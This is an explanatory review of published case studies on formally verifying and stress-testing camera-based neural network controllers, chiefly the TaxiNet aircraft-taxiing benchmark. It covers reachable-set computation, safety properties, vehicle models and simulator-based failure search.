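# Closed-loop verification of camera-based autonomous controllers: the published case studies

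## What it takes to analyse a camera and a controller as one loop

A camera-based autonomous controller turns images into commands. On a taxiing aircraft, it uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, then sets the steering. On a car, it might control the brakes. A neural network processes the pixels through a long chain of simple arithmetic, with coefficients learned from example images. Each command moves the vehicle, which changes what the camera sees and therefore the next command. This cycle is called a closed loop. Closed-loop verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that the vehicle stays safe for every starting position and every image in a stated range, whereas test drives and simulations cover only the runs carried out.

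### Once round the loop

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the cycle as a single equation:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

The state s(t) is the short list of numbers that describes the vehicle at step t. The camera P turns that state into an image, the controller C turns the image into a command, and the dynamics f (the equations of motion) turn the current state and the command into the next state.

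Several of the published analyses use the same simulated aircraft, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 metres per second down a runway of Grant County International Airport in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe its state with two numbers: the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, the angle between its direction and the centreline.

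Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres to one side of the centreline and points straight down the runway. A perception network, the part of C that estimates position, receives an image from the wing camera and outputs 2 metres and 0 degrees if it makes no mistake. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the first estimate minus 0.44 times the second, or about −1.5. (The unit must be degrees, since 1.5 radians would put the wheels almost sideways.) Over the next second the aircraft turns about 1.5 degrees towards the centreline and begins to approach it at about 13 centimetres per second. The camera then takes another picture from the new position and the cycle repeats. The network's errors therefore affect which images it receives later. If it had output 1 metre instead of 2, the turn would have been half as sharp and the camera would have taken the next picture from a slightly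 different position.

### Why a check on single images is not enough

Much of the research on image networks concerns local robustness. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the usual definition: if each pixel of a given image changes by less than δ, the network's output changes by less than ε. Such a proof is useful, but it does not establish how large an ε the vehicle can tolerate.

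Suppose a network's position estimate is never wrong by more than half a metre. If the error changes sign from one image to the next, most of it cancels. If it always points the same way, the aircraft ends up rolling half a metre to one side of the line, which is acceptable on a runway 20 metres wide. If it steers the aircraft outward each time the aircraft is already moving away from the line, the swings can grow. The guarantee for a single image is the same in all three cases. Julian and colleagues found sequences of 11 to 46 disturbed images that steered the simulated Cessna off the taxiway, with no pixel altered by more than 4 per cent of its brightness range.

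Runs can also have many more steps than that. The taxiing controller updates its steering once a second, but *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses an emergency braking benchmark whose controller issues 20 commands a second for 238 steps.

A network may also be badly wrong on some image without making the vehicle unsafe, because the controller can use the next few images to correct the mistake before it matters. A list of images on which the network fails therefore does not show whether the vehicle is safe. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) makes this point against testing the vision module in isolation.

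### What a proof has to show

A common safety requirement is the reach-avoid property, under which every run must reach a goal set and never enter an unsafe set. For the Cessna, the goal set could be a narrow strip around the centreline, and the unsafe set is every state with a cross-track error above 10 metres, the distance from the centreline to the runway's edge.

Proving such a property requires the reachable set, which Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) define in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* as all the states that a system can reach from any permitted start under any permitted disturbance. If the Cessna may start anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, its reachable set after five seconds consists of every pair of position and heading it could have at that moment, from any of those starts and with any images the camera might have delivered.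 Simulation cannot try every start, because there are infinitely many. Althoff and colleagues also point out that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable.

The solution is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. Suppose the aircraft is between 9.0 and 9.2 metres from the centreline, points between 1 and 2 degrees outward, and has its wheels straight. One second later, its distance is between 9.09 and 9.37 metres. A program might store the possible states as a box, which pairs every distance in that range with every heading between 1 and 2 degrees. The box includes the combination of 9.09 metres and 2 degrees, which the aircraft cannot reach, because at 2 degrees it moves 17 centimetres outward in that second and ends up at least 9.17 metres from the centreline.

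The surplus does no harm here because the whole box lies inside 10 metres, and so does every state the aircraft can really reach at that moment. If the box had crossed the runway edge, the result would have been inconclusive, since the part over the edge might contain only impossible states like the one above. The next step of the calculation starts from the full box, including the impossible states, so the surplus tends to grow with the length of the run. Analysts try to limit it by dividing the state space into many small cells and treating each one separately, which takes more computing.

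A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the modelled system is unsafe. A method that correctly computes an over-approximation of the reachable states is sound because it leaves out no state that the model can reach. This guarantee covers only the model, however. If the real camera delivers a picture that the camera model cannot produce, the aircraft can roll onto the grass even though the proof contains no error.

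A counterexample is a specific start and set of conditions from which the system violates its property, and finding one proves that the property does not always hold. For example, an aircraft 9.5 metres from the centreline and pointing 20 degrees outward crosses the edge in well under half a second, even with a perfect perception network, so no one can prove that the Cessna stays on the runway from every position and heading. Less obvious counterexamples can be sought by falsification, a directed search for a run that violates the property, usually with a simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification from two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating how probable failure is. Finding no failure in a million taxi runs does not prove that the next run will satisfy the property.

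A finished analysis therefore labels each cell of the state space as satisfying, violating or unknown, to use Geng and colleagues' terms. An unknown cell may be safe but have a box too wide to prove it, or it may be dangerous but have a failing run that nobody has found.

### What a neural network verifier returns

These proofs rely heavily on neural network verifiers. A verifier takes a trained network and a box of inputs (a lower and an upper limit for each input number) and returns bounds that the outputs cannot leave. Equivalently, it decides whether any input in the box can produce a forbidden output. A simple verifier calculates these bounds one layer at a time. If a unit subtracts b from a, and both lie between 0 and 1, the verifier records a result between −1 and 1, even if a and b always rise and fall together and their difference stays close to zero. Such bounds are valid but loose,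 and a verifier can tighten them by splitting the box and repeating the calculation on the pieces. The strongest tool in the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of this bounding with systematic splitting. In that competition, a proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer within the time limit earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

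The analysis is fairly routine when the controller's input is the state itself. The analyst gives the verifier a cell of positions and headings, gets back a range of steering angles, and applies the equations of motion to both to get the next box of positions and headings. A camera-based controller takes an image as input instead, so the analyst has to supply a set of images.

### The missing formula for the camera

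The loop equation has three parts. The dynamics f take a few lines of trigonometry and the controller C is a file of known coefficients, but nobody has a formula for the third part, P. Covering the taxiing problem in full would require defining, as Katz and colleagues put it, "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

Limits on each pixel are too loose to describe the images a camera can produce. A box wide enough to hold every picture of the runway, in any light and with or without skid marks, also holds an immense number of images of visual noise, on which the network's output can be anything. Dividing the box into cells is also infeasible. Katz and colleagues divide each of the two state variables into 128 intervals, which makes 16,384 cells. Their images have only 128 pixels, but splitting each pixel's range in two would make 2^128 cells, or about 3 × 10^38.

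The same position and heading can give many different images, depending on the light, the weather and whether the aircraft is beside a painted dash of the centreline or a gap. The short form of the loop equation leaves out this variation. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) therefore gives the camera a second input, e, for the environment, so that P(s) becomes P(s, e). Any proof then has to state which values of e it covers.

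In their survey of the field, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, observe that it is unrealistic to specify "lane markings" as a pattern of pixel colours, but easy to specify how far an estimated distance may stray from the true one. Some researchers have followed that hint and others have tried to model the images after all. The replacements for the camera fall into four groups:

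- Scene geometry: Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, calculate the image from the position of the aircraft, the shape of the runway and the optics of a pinhole camera.
- Trained generator: Katz and colleagues train a second neural network to produce runway images from a position and a heading, and join it to the controller so that a verifier can treat the two as one network.
- Bounded error: *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* removes both the camera and the perception network and puts in their place a set of permitted estimates for each true state, chosen so that the vehicle stays safe.
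- Measured error rates: Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, also remove both, and substitute a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reported each true state as each estimated state.

If the camera is modelled with scene geometry or a trained generator, the verifier has to analyse the perception network itself, so the network's size limits what can be verified. Bounded errors or measured rates can stand in for the network, which can then be any size, but the result depends on how well a finite set of images represents what the camera will see in service. With measured rates, the analysis also gives a probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway rather than a proof that it stays on.

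### Two networks called TaxiNet

The name TaxiNet covers networks whose input sizes differ by a factor of more than 1,600. Boeing developed the original for an experimental system that follows taxiway centrelines. Julian and colleagues trained a much smaller network for the simulated Cessna, and Akinwande and colleagues call this smaller network TinyTaxiNet. Both networks output cross-track error and heading error, and the survey by Mitra and colleagues lists analyses of both under the same case study, "Airplane Center-line Tracking".

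| | Boeing's TaxiNet | The small version |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 360 × 200 pixels, colour | 8 × 16 pixels, grey |
| Numbers per image | 216,000 | 128 |
| Network | 24 layers, five of them convolutional | 3 hidden layers, 32 units in all |
| Source of the images | Test set of 11,108 images from the industrial partner | X-Plane 11 simulator |
| Analysed in | Păsăreanu and colleagues | Julian and colleagues; Katz and colleagues |

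The small version starts from colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, nearly the same size as Boeing's. Julian and colleagues crop out the sky and the nose of the aircraft, convert the rest to grey at 128 by 256 pixels, and cut it into 128 squares. They reduce each square to one pixel, the average of its 16 brightest, which keeps the painted lines visible. They then shift all the values so that their mean is 0.5, to make the network less sensitive to changes in lighting. They chose the small format partly so that a verifier could handle it. The type of unit also matters, because in 2021 most verifiers required piecewise linear units. The small network uses ReLU units, which meet this requirement because they output either zero or their input unchanged. Boeing's network contains smoothly curved ELU units, which is one of the reasons Păsăreanu and colleagues give for not using off-the-shelf checks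 on it.

Results for one network do not carry over to the other. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states, but their proof covers only the small network and its 128 grey pixels. Boeing's network has different coefficients and receives fine detail that the shrinking procedure removes, so it may fail where the small one succeeds. Similarly, the average errors that Păsăreanu and colleagues report for Boeing's network, 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading, do not indicate how accurate the small one is.

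## Stating the safety property and modelling the vehicle

Two analysts studying aircraft taxiing can reach different conclusions about the same network because each has to decide which states count as failures and how the aircraft responds to commands. The published studies differ in both choices.

### Choosing the limit

Boeing's main requirement for its own TaxiNet was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested this requirement in 30-second simulated runs. They also wanted to include runs that start up to 8 metres from the centreline, which can violate the requirement before the aircraft moves. For those runs, they relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft has 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and must then stay there until the run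 ends.

Păsăreanu and colleagues took much wider limits from their industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline, because it would be hard to steer back from a larger angle. For the simulated Cessna, Julian and colleagues and Katz and colleagues count a failure only when the aircraft reaches the runway edge, 10 metres from the centreline.

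A single run shows how these requirements differ. Suppose the Cessna has a perfect perception network and follows the steering rule and equations of motion that Katz and colleagues use. It starts 7 metres from the centreline, pointing 20 degrees outward. It drifts out to 8.3 metres during the first two seconds, then turns back. After 10 seconds it is still 2.2 metres from the line, and it gets within 1.5 metres after about 11.5 seconds.

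| Requirement | Used by | Time covered | Verdict on the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always within 1.5 m | Fremont and colleagues | 30 seconds | Violated at the start |
| Within 1.5 m after at most 10 s, then stay | Fremont and colleagues | 30 seconds | Violated (2.2 m at 10 s) |
| Never beyond 8 m | Păsăreanu and colleagues | A chosen number of steps | Violated (8.3 m) |
| Never beyond 35 degrees | Păsăreanu and colleagues | A chosen number of steps | Satisfied (20 degrees at most) |
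| Never beyond 10 m | Julian and colleagues | 200 m of runway, or 40 seconds | Satisfied |
| Never beyond 10 m | Katz and colleagues | Unlimited | Satisfied |

Fremont and colleagues allowed starts up to 8 metres out and 30 degrees off, so this start is within their range. They chose the range so that their aircraft could always get back in time. With the Cessna's steering rule, the aircraft does not get back in time, even with perfect estimates of position and heading. An analyst who combined their requirement with this rule would therefore find a violation that the camera did not cause.

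The choice of limit can also affect which of two networks looks better. In about 4,000 simulated runs, the TaxiNet that Fremont and colleagues received met the relaxed 1.5-metre requirement 55.2 per cent of the time, but left the runway in only 9.1 per cent of runs. They then trained two replacements, which met the relaxed requirement almost equally often, in 82 and 83 per cent of runs, but one left the runway in 3.9 per cent and the other in 0.6 per cent.

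Katz and colleagues add a second property, that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre of the runway. They compute the reachable set second by second until it stops changing, and the width of the final set gives the distance within which the aircraft is guaranteed to stay. This seems a sensible way to avoid fixing a distance in advance, although someone still has to judge whether the resulting width is acceptable.

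### Two equations for an aircraft

The Cessna proofs use a kinematic model, which describes how the aircraft moves without calculating the forces on it. At each step, the model updates the cross-track error p and the heading error θ:

p ← p + v Δt sin(θ)

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan(φ)

The speed v is 5 metres per second, the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, and φ is the steering angle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses a time step Δt of 0.05 seconds. The steering angle stays fixed for 20 of these steps, until the next image arrives.

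The first equation describes the aircraft's sideways motion. The second follows from the circle the aircraft rolls round, which has radius L/tan(φ) when the front wheel is at an angle φ. Because v and L are both 5, the turning rate in radians per second is tan(φ). A steering angle of 10 degrees turns the aircraft at about 10 degrees per second round a circle of radius 28 metres.

The model suits a proof because sine and tangent both increase over the angles involved. The largest next value of p therefore comes from the largest p and θ in a cell, and the other limits follow similarly, so four short calculations give a box containing all the next states. The box is larger than necessary because it ignores how the steering angle depends on the position within the cell.

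A verifier can fail even on these two equations. Cai and colleagues tried to keep that dependence by attaching the equations to the network as an extra layer and passing the combined network to α,β-CROWN. This failed because the verifier's first rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite. They instead replaced the equations with linear approximations plus a margin for the error.

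The model omits tyre slip, which can keep a real aircraft from going where its wheels point. It also omits steering delay, crosswind and changes in speed. It does not track the aircraft's distance along the runway, so the runway is in effect straight and endless, and the camera model has to account for any change in the markings along it.

Some of these omissions are large enough to matter. In the example run, a half-second steering delay would carry the aircraft about 0.85 metres further out before any correction began. This is half the distance between the aircraft and the runway edge when they were closest.

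Akinwande and colleagues restate the taxiing problem in a form that allows for disturbances, which are drawn from a set of possible values and added to the equations of motion at every step. They set the disturbance to zero for both taxiing and emergency braking. A steady sideways drift of 0.1 metres per second would move the vehicle only 5 millimetres per step, but 1.6 metres over their 16-second window if the controller did not correct it. A proof that included this drift would have to allow for it at every step.

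The simulator studies have less of this weakness, because Julian et al. and Fremont et al. used X-Plane to calculate the aircraft's motion as well as the images. The failures they found therefore come from a fuller aircraft model than the proofs use, and a starting state that is safe under the two equations could still fail in X-Plane.

### Simpler vehicles still

The taxiing model is among the more detailed in this literature. In the drone studies, the aircraft moves at exactly the commanded velocity and keeps a fixed orientation. This simplification affects the images as well as the motion, because a real quadrotor must tilt to accelerate, and a camera fixed to its frame tilts with it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing aircraft flies at constant speed, and the controller sets only its pitch.

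Păsăreanu and colleagues use no equations of motion. They divide position into five bands and heading into three (left, straight and right), and give the controller three commands. If an aircraft in the centre band points straight and turns left, one step later it is in the next band and pointing left. If it turns left again while pointing left, the model counts it as having passed 35 degrees. The model has no turning rate, so the calculated probability of exceeding 35 degrees is the probability that a perception error makes the controller turn the aircraft further in the direction it already points. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also uses an idealised model with discrete states, for a small simulated racing car.

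The emergency braking benchmark has two state variables, the distance to a stationary obstacle and the car's speed. According to Akinwande and colleagues, who took the constants from the published model, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. Even from the fastest starting speed, 30 m/s, a car that never brakes stops in just under 11.9 seconds, the length of the period analysed. Every controller therefore meets the requirement to stop eventually, so only the requirement to stop before the obstacle tests the controller.

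### Why faster steering is harder to verify

One update a second is slow for a steering system. More frequent updates normally improve control, because the controller acts on newer images and corrects mistakes sooner, but they can also make safety harder to prove. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, repeated a cell-by-cell analysis of the taxiing system at several rates. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from 90 per cent of the state space at one update a second, 89 per cent at two, 76 per cent at ten, and none of it at a hundred.

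Rounding to whole cells causes this. A cell of the taxiing grid is about 17 centimetres wide and covers a little under half a degree of heading. At 100 updates a second, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees outward moves about 4 millimetres sideways between updates. If its possible positions fill one cell, after one update they overlap the next cell by 4 millimetres, and the analysis counts that entire cell as reachable. After another update, the same thing happens at the far side of the new cell.

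In the analysis, the aircraft can move 17 centimetres sideways every hundredth of a second, so it can get from the centreline to the runway edge in about 0.6 seconds. Steering does not rule this out, because one update turns the aircraft by only a few hundredths of a degree. That is too little to move all its possible headings out of their cell, so the original heading remains possible indefinitely.

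Cai and colleagues met the same problem in emergency braking at 20 commands a second. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove any state safe, not even one with the car almost at rest and nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. In that state the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but each cell is 60 centimetres long, so rounding to whole cells moved the car cell by cell into the obstacle in the analysis.

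They reduced the rounding by analysing three steps at once, which still left 38.7 per cent of the cells undecided. Slowing the controller from 20 commands a second to ten cut the undecided share to 7.4 per cent, and slowing it to five cut the share to 3.5 per cent. The braking became slightly worse, as the number of cells in which simulation found a collision rose by 1.7 and 4.4 per cent respectively. In 2026 Akinwande and colleagues analysed the original 20-command version with the same camera surrogate and showed that all but one of the 3,868 undecided cells were safe, so almost all of them had been undecided because the earlier analysis was imprecise.

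The area proved safe is therefore a poor guide to the best control rate. Using it as the measure also gives an analyst a reason to choose a slow controller for the benchmark, but a proof for that controller does not carry over to a faster one on the vehicle.

### Steering that never pauses

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead let the steering respond continuously. The two equations then become differential equations, which give the rates of change of p and θ at every instant. Existing tools can compute reachable sets for differential equations, but not when the equations include a large neural network, and neural network verifiers handle only one pass from input to output. The team therefore replaced the network, cell by cell, with something simple enough for the reachability tools to handle.

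For each cell, the method goes through these steps:

1. Simulate short runs from random points in the cell, and draw a region around their starting and finishing points. Enlarge the region by a chosen percentage, in case the samples missed the worst run.
2. Fit a linear formula that gives the steering angle from p and θ within that region. Record how far the network's output lies above and below the formula, and add this range to the formula as an uncertainty.
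3. Use the reachability tool CORA to compute every state the aircraft can pass through during one time step with this formula in control. If any of them lies outside the region, enlarge the region and repeat.
4. Record which cells the aircraft can be in at the end of the time step.

The result is a map of possible moves between cells. Tracing these moves backwards from the cells beyond the runway edge identifies every starting cell that might lead there, and the remaining cells count as safe. The steering changes throughout each time step, but rounding to cells happens only at the end of the step, so a high control rate doesn't add rounding error.

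With this method the share counted as safe is 84 per cent, well above the results for 10 and 100 updates a second but below the 90 per cent at one update a second. Each linear formula adds uncertainty that the real controller does not have, so the lower figure does not mean that continuous steering is less safe. For starts within 9 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of heading, the reachable set shrinks to a small area in the middle of the runway.

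The computed set is guaranteed to include every state the aircraft can reach only if the network's steering angle always stays within the range that the formula in step 2 allows. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore used two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to try to confirm the range for each cell. For around 80 per cent of cells, neither tool could confirm or refute it. Most of the α,β-CROWN queries were still unfinished after 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors.

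Most of the cells that the tools settled passed. In the few that failed, the network's output was about 5 per cent outside the permitted range. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened all the ranges by 10 per cent. This lowered the safe share only slightly, to 83 per cent, but the verifiers did about as badly on the new queries as on the old ones.

The 83 per cent is therefore not yet a proof. Keeping only the cells whose formulas passed the check would not make it one, because a run that starts in one of these cells goes on through others, and an error in any of those could hide a route off the runway. The figure is still informative, because widening every range by a tenth reduced it so little, but there is no guarantee that a tenth is enough.

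ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect that the form of the query caused the trouble. Verifiers normally check the output against fixed limits, but here the limits change with the input, so the team had to add a connection that carries the input values through to the network's output. The network is not especially large. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists LinearizeNN, the benchmark ArjomandBigdeli and Bak built from these queries, with 203,000 parameters and only four inputs: the two state variables and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues listed 60 queries with 15 minutes for each. Its total of 15 hours was the largest time allowance of any benchmark that year.

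Real controllers fall between the two cases. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that most run at a nominally fixed rate that fluctuates slightly, and they leave this variation to later work. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for vehicles that move continuously while each command stays fixed until the next update, which is closer to how a digital controller works. The method alternates between bounding the network's command and following the differential equations until the next command. But its controller receives the state directly, so applying the method to taxiing would still require a model of the camera.

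## Searching for failures in a flight simulator

A verifier can run for days on a false property without proving it, so analysts look for failures first. A run in a simulator takes seconds, needs no mathematical model of the camera, works with a network of any size and can refute the property. Simulation quickly refuted the requirement for Boeing's TaxiNet. Nearly half of the runs violated it, so it could not be proved without changing the network or narrowing the conditions.

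### How close a run came to failing

Fremont and colleagues searched with VerifAI, a toolkit that picks the conditions for each test, passes them to a simulator and scores the result. The score, called robustness, is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin. For Boeing's strict 1.5-metre requirement, it is

ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline during the run)

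The relaxed requirement counts only the distances from the tenth second onwards. The earlier example run, with the Cessna still 2.2 metres from the line after 10 seconds, scores 1.5 − 2.2 = −0.7. An aircraft that stayed within 0.4 metres from then on would score +1.1.

If each simulation run gets a score instead of a plain pass or fail, a search program can try more conditions like those that nearly caused a failure. An analyst can also plot the score against the time of day or the weather to see how each affects it.

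### Six parameters and 4,000 runs

Before each X-Plane run, a short program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, set six parameters:

- the distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side
- the distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- the heading, up to 30 degrees either way
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the cloud, from six types between clear and stormy
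- the rain, which was absent in two thirds of runs and otherwise between 25 and 100 per cent, because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below about 25.

Fremont and colleagues also included a tyre mark on the runway at first, but dropped it when it made almost no difference. The Boeing members of the team did not tell the Berkeley members which images the network was trained on, so the Berkeley members could not target known gaps in the training data. After a first round of experiments, the Berkeley members learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated all the experiments on it, and the published figures come from that copy.

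The first search drew conditions uniformly at random for just over 4,000 runs of 30 seconds, about 33 hours of simulated taxiing. TaxiNet succeeded in 55.2 per cent of these runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. Neither rate is to be expected in service, because uniform draws include many extreme starting positions, whereas an aircraft that has lined up normally will seldom start 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it.

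### Isolating the causes

Plotting the score against each parameter showed that almost every run in the late morning met the requirement, while runs in the early morning consistently failed. Scores were fairly even along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where they fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft was more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

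The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Too much light could not explain the 2 pm result, since the network did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. Fremont and colleagues then noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that cloud makes the shadow much fainter.

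To test this, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. The score swung up and down through the afternoon only when the shadows were on. This is better evidence than they had for the other two causes, dim morning light and the crossing runway, which they inferred from the plots, the images and the map.

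To find out whether the network or the steering rule was at fault, the team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failing runs. Every run then met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network. This test takes little effort and is worth doing before retraining.

### Retraining, and the attempts that did worse

The simplest remedy was a new training set of the same size, with images from the same random scenes that the search had used. Fremont and colleagues made one version with ordinary random draws and another with a Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly, without the clumps and gaps of random sampling. For a third version, they used more images from the parts of the runway where the network did badly. The stretch around the crossing supplied 50 per cent of the images instead of 20, and the first 400 metres supplied 35 per cent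 instead of 20.

They also trained the first of these new networks further on a fifth more images, taken from the general scenes, from the crossing alone, or from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned.

| Training images | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, even sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
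| New set, more from weak stretches | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random-draw set plus 20% more of the same | 85% | Not reported |
| Random-draw set plus 20% learned failures | 82% | Not reported |
| Random-draw set plus 20% from the crossing | 73% | Not reported |

With about 4,000 runs per network, the one-point gain from even sampling could easily be chance. The drop in runs that left the runway is much too large to be chance variation between runs, but some of it may be random variation in training, since each recipe produced only one network.

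The learned distribution came from cross-entropy sampling, which runs batches of tests and shifts its draws towards the conditions that scored worst. After around 1,200 runs, about 79 per cent of the draws fell between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway and 16 per cent in the 200 metres before that, so the method had located the crossing without a map. But training on the conditions it found did not improve on the starting network, and adding only images of the crossing lowered the success rate by nine percentage points.

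The likely reason is that the crossing images covered only 200 of the 2,000 metres where runs could start. Better performance there can help at most a tenth of the starts, while worse performance elsewhere affects all the others. The network trained with more images from the weak stretches had the same problem to a lesser degree. It did better near the crossing, though it still typically strayed by several metres there, but it did worse than the two general networks over the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say the remaining 14 per cent of failures is clearly too many for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

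### The likeliest sequence of small disturbances

Julian and colleagues first tested the small network on the simulated Cessna with random runs, and found nothing wrong. In 400 runs under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds, and its heading error was always below 2 degrees.

The researchers then used adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) traces a notable early use to a prototype system for avoiding mid-air collisions. The method uses reinforcement learning, which normally trains a controller to succeed through trial and reward. Here the controller stays fixed, and the training rewards disturbances in its surroundings that make it fail.

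Here the disturbances were changes to the camera images, one per second. Each image has 128 pixels, far too many to search directly over dozens of images. Julian and colleagues reduced the choice to a single number per image:

1. The search picks a limit δ on the change to any pixel, and a direction in which to push the steering.
2. Marabou, a neural network verifier, decides whether any disturbance within δ can change the steering command by at least a given amount. Ten such queries run in parallel with different amounts, and repeated rounds narrow in on the largest change possible.
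3. The program adds that disturbance to the image, and X-Plane advances by one second.

In this arrangement, the verifier supplies the worst disturbance of a given size, and the search selects the sequence of sizes and directions. The verifier does not prove anything about the aircraft.

The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's assumed probability, so the total reward ranks whole sequences by likelihood. A step that takes the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline ends the run without a penalty. If the aircraft covers 200 metres of runway without failing, the search receives a large penalty that grows with the aircraft's distance from failure.

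The scoring treats disturbances as normally distributed, so small ones count as more likely than large ones. The published scores match a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the brightness range. At that value, a disturbance of 2.8 per cent carries a penalty of about 4.8 points, and one of 4 per cent about 8.9. A short sequence of strong disturbances can therefore rank as more likely than a long sequence of weak ones.

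| Search method | Choices per image | Largest pixel change | Images until failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 2.0% | None found | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 2.7% | None found | – |
| Tree search | 2 | 2.8% | 26 | −125.8 |
| Tree search | 2 | 3.5% | 21 | −147.9 |
| Tree search | 2 | 4.0% | 11 | −98.1 |
| Tree search | 6 | 3.5% | 46 | −249.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 3.5% | 27 | −166.7 |

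Tree search extends the most promising sequences from one starting state and took 1 to 6 hours. Deep Q-learning trains a second network to evaluate disturbances from any starting state and took 24 to 36 hours.

The search does not always find the most likely failure. When tree search had six choices per image, the two strongest were the same two that the simpler search had at 3.5 per cent. The sequence that scored −147.9 was therefore still available, but tree search returned one that scored −249.5. For the same reason, finding no failures at 2.7 per cent is weak evidence that none exist.

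As a baseline, Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with a random search. For each image, they tried 5,000 random disturbances, which took about as long as running Marabou, and kept the one that changed the steering most. With random pixel changes of up to 3.5 per cent, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

At 4 per cent, pushing the steering the same way every time took the aircraft off the taxiway. That was not enough at 3.5 per cent, but the search found a less obvious sequence of disturbances that turned the aircraft right, then sharply left, so that it swung across the centreline and off the far side. The disturbed images had darker edge lines, and the largest steering changes came as the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the team replayed the disturbances from other points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed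 in a gap reached the edge.

### Which failures could happen

A low sun, a crossing runway and a shadow all occur at real airports. An engineer can photograph them, add them to the training images or forbid taxiing in those conditions. The worst-case pixel patterns are harder to interpret. The probability that Julian and colleagues assign to a disturbance depends only on its largest pixel change, so a pattern tuned against the network using Marabou counts as no rarer than random speckle of the same strength. Their baseline suggests it is much rarer, since choosing the worst of 5,000 random patterns at every step moved the aircraft less than halfway to the edge. The log-likelihoods are useful for comparing sequences, but they give little information about how often an aircraft would fail.

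However, a deliberate attacker could supply such patterns. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulates taxiing with the same steering rule and image size as the Cessna studies. A filter that overrides unsafe commands keeps the simulated aircraft on the runway despite adversarial images, and takes about 0.03 seconds of computing per step.

Scene-level search can also miss failures, because it covers only the parameters that someone thought to list. None of the six parameters in the VerifAI study would produce a puddle or worn paint. A pixel search needs no such list, and it can reveal a weakness that an analyst can then check in ordinary scenes, as it did with the gaps between the dashes.

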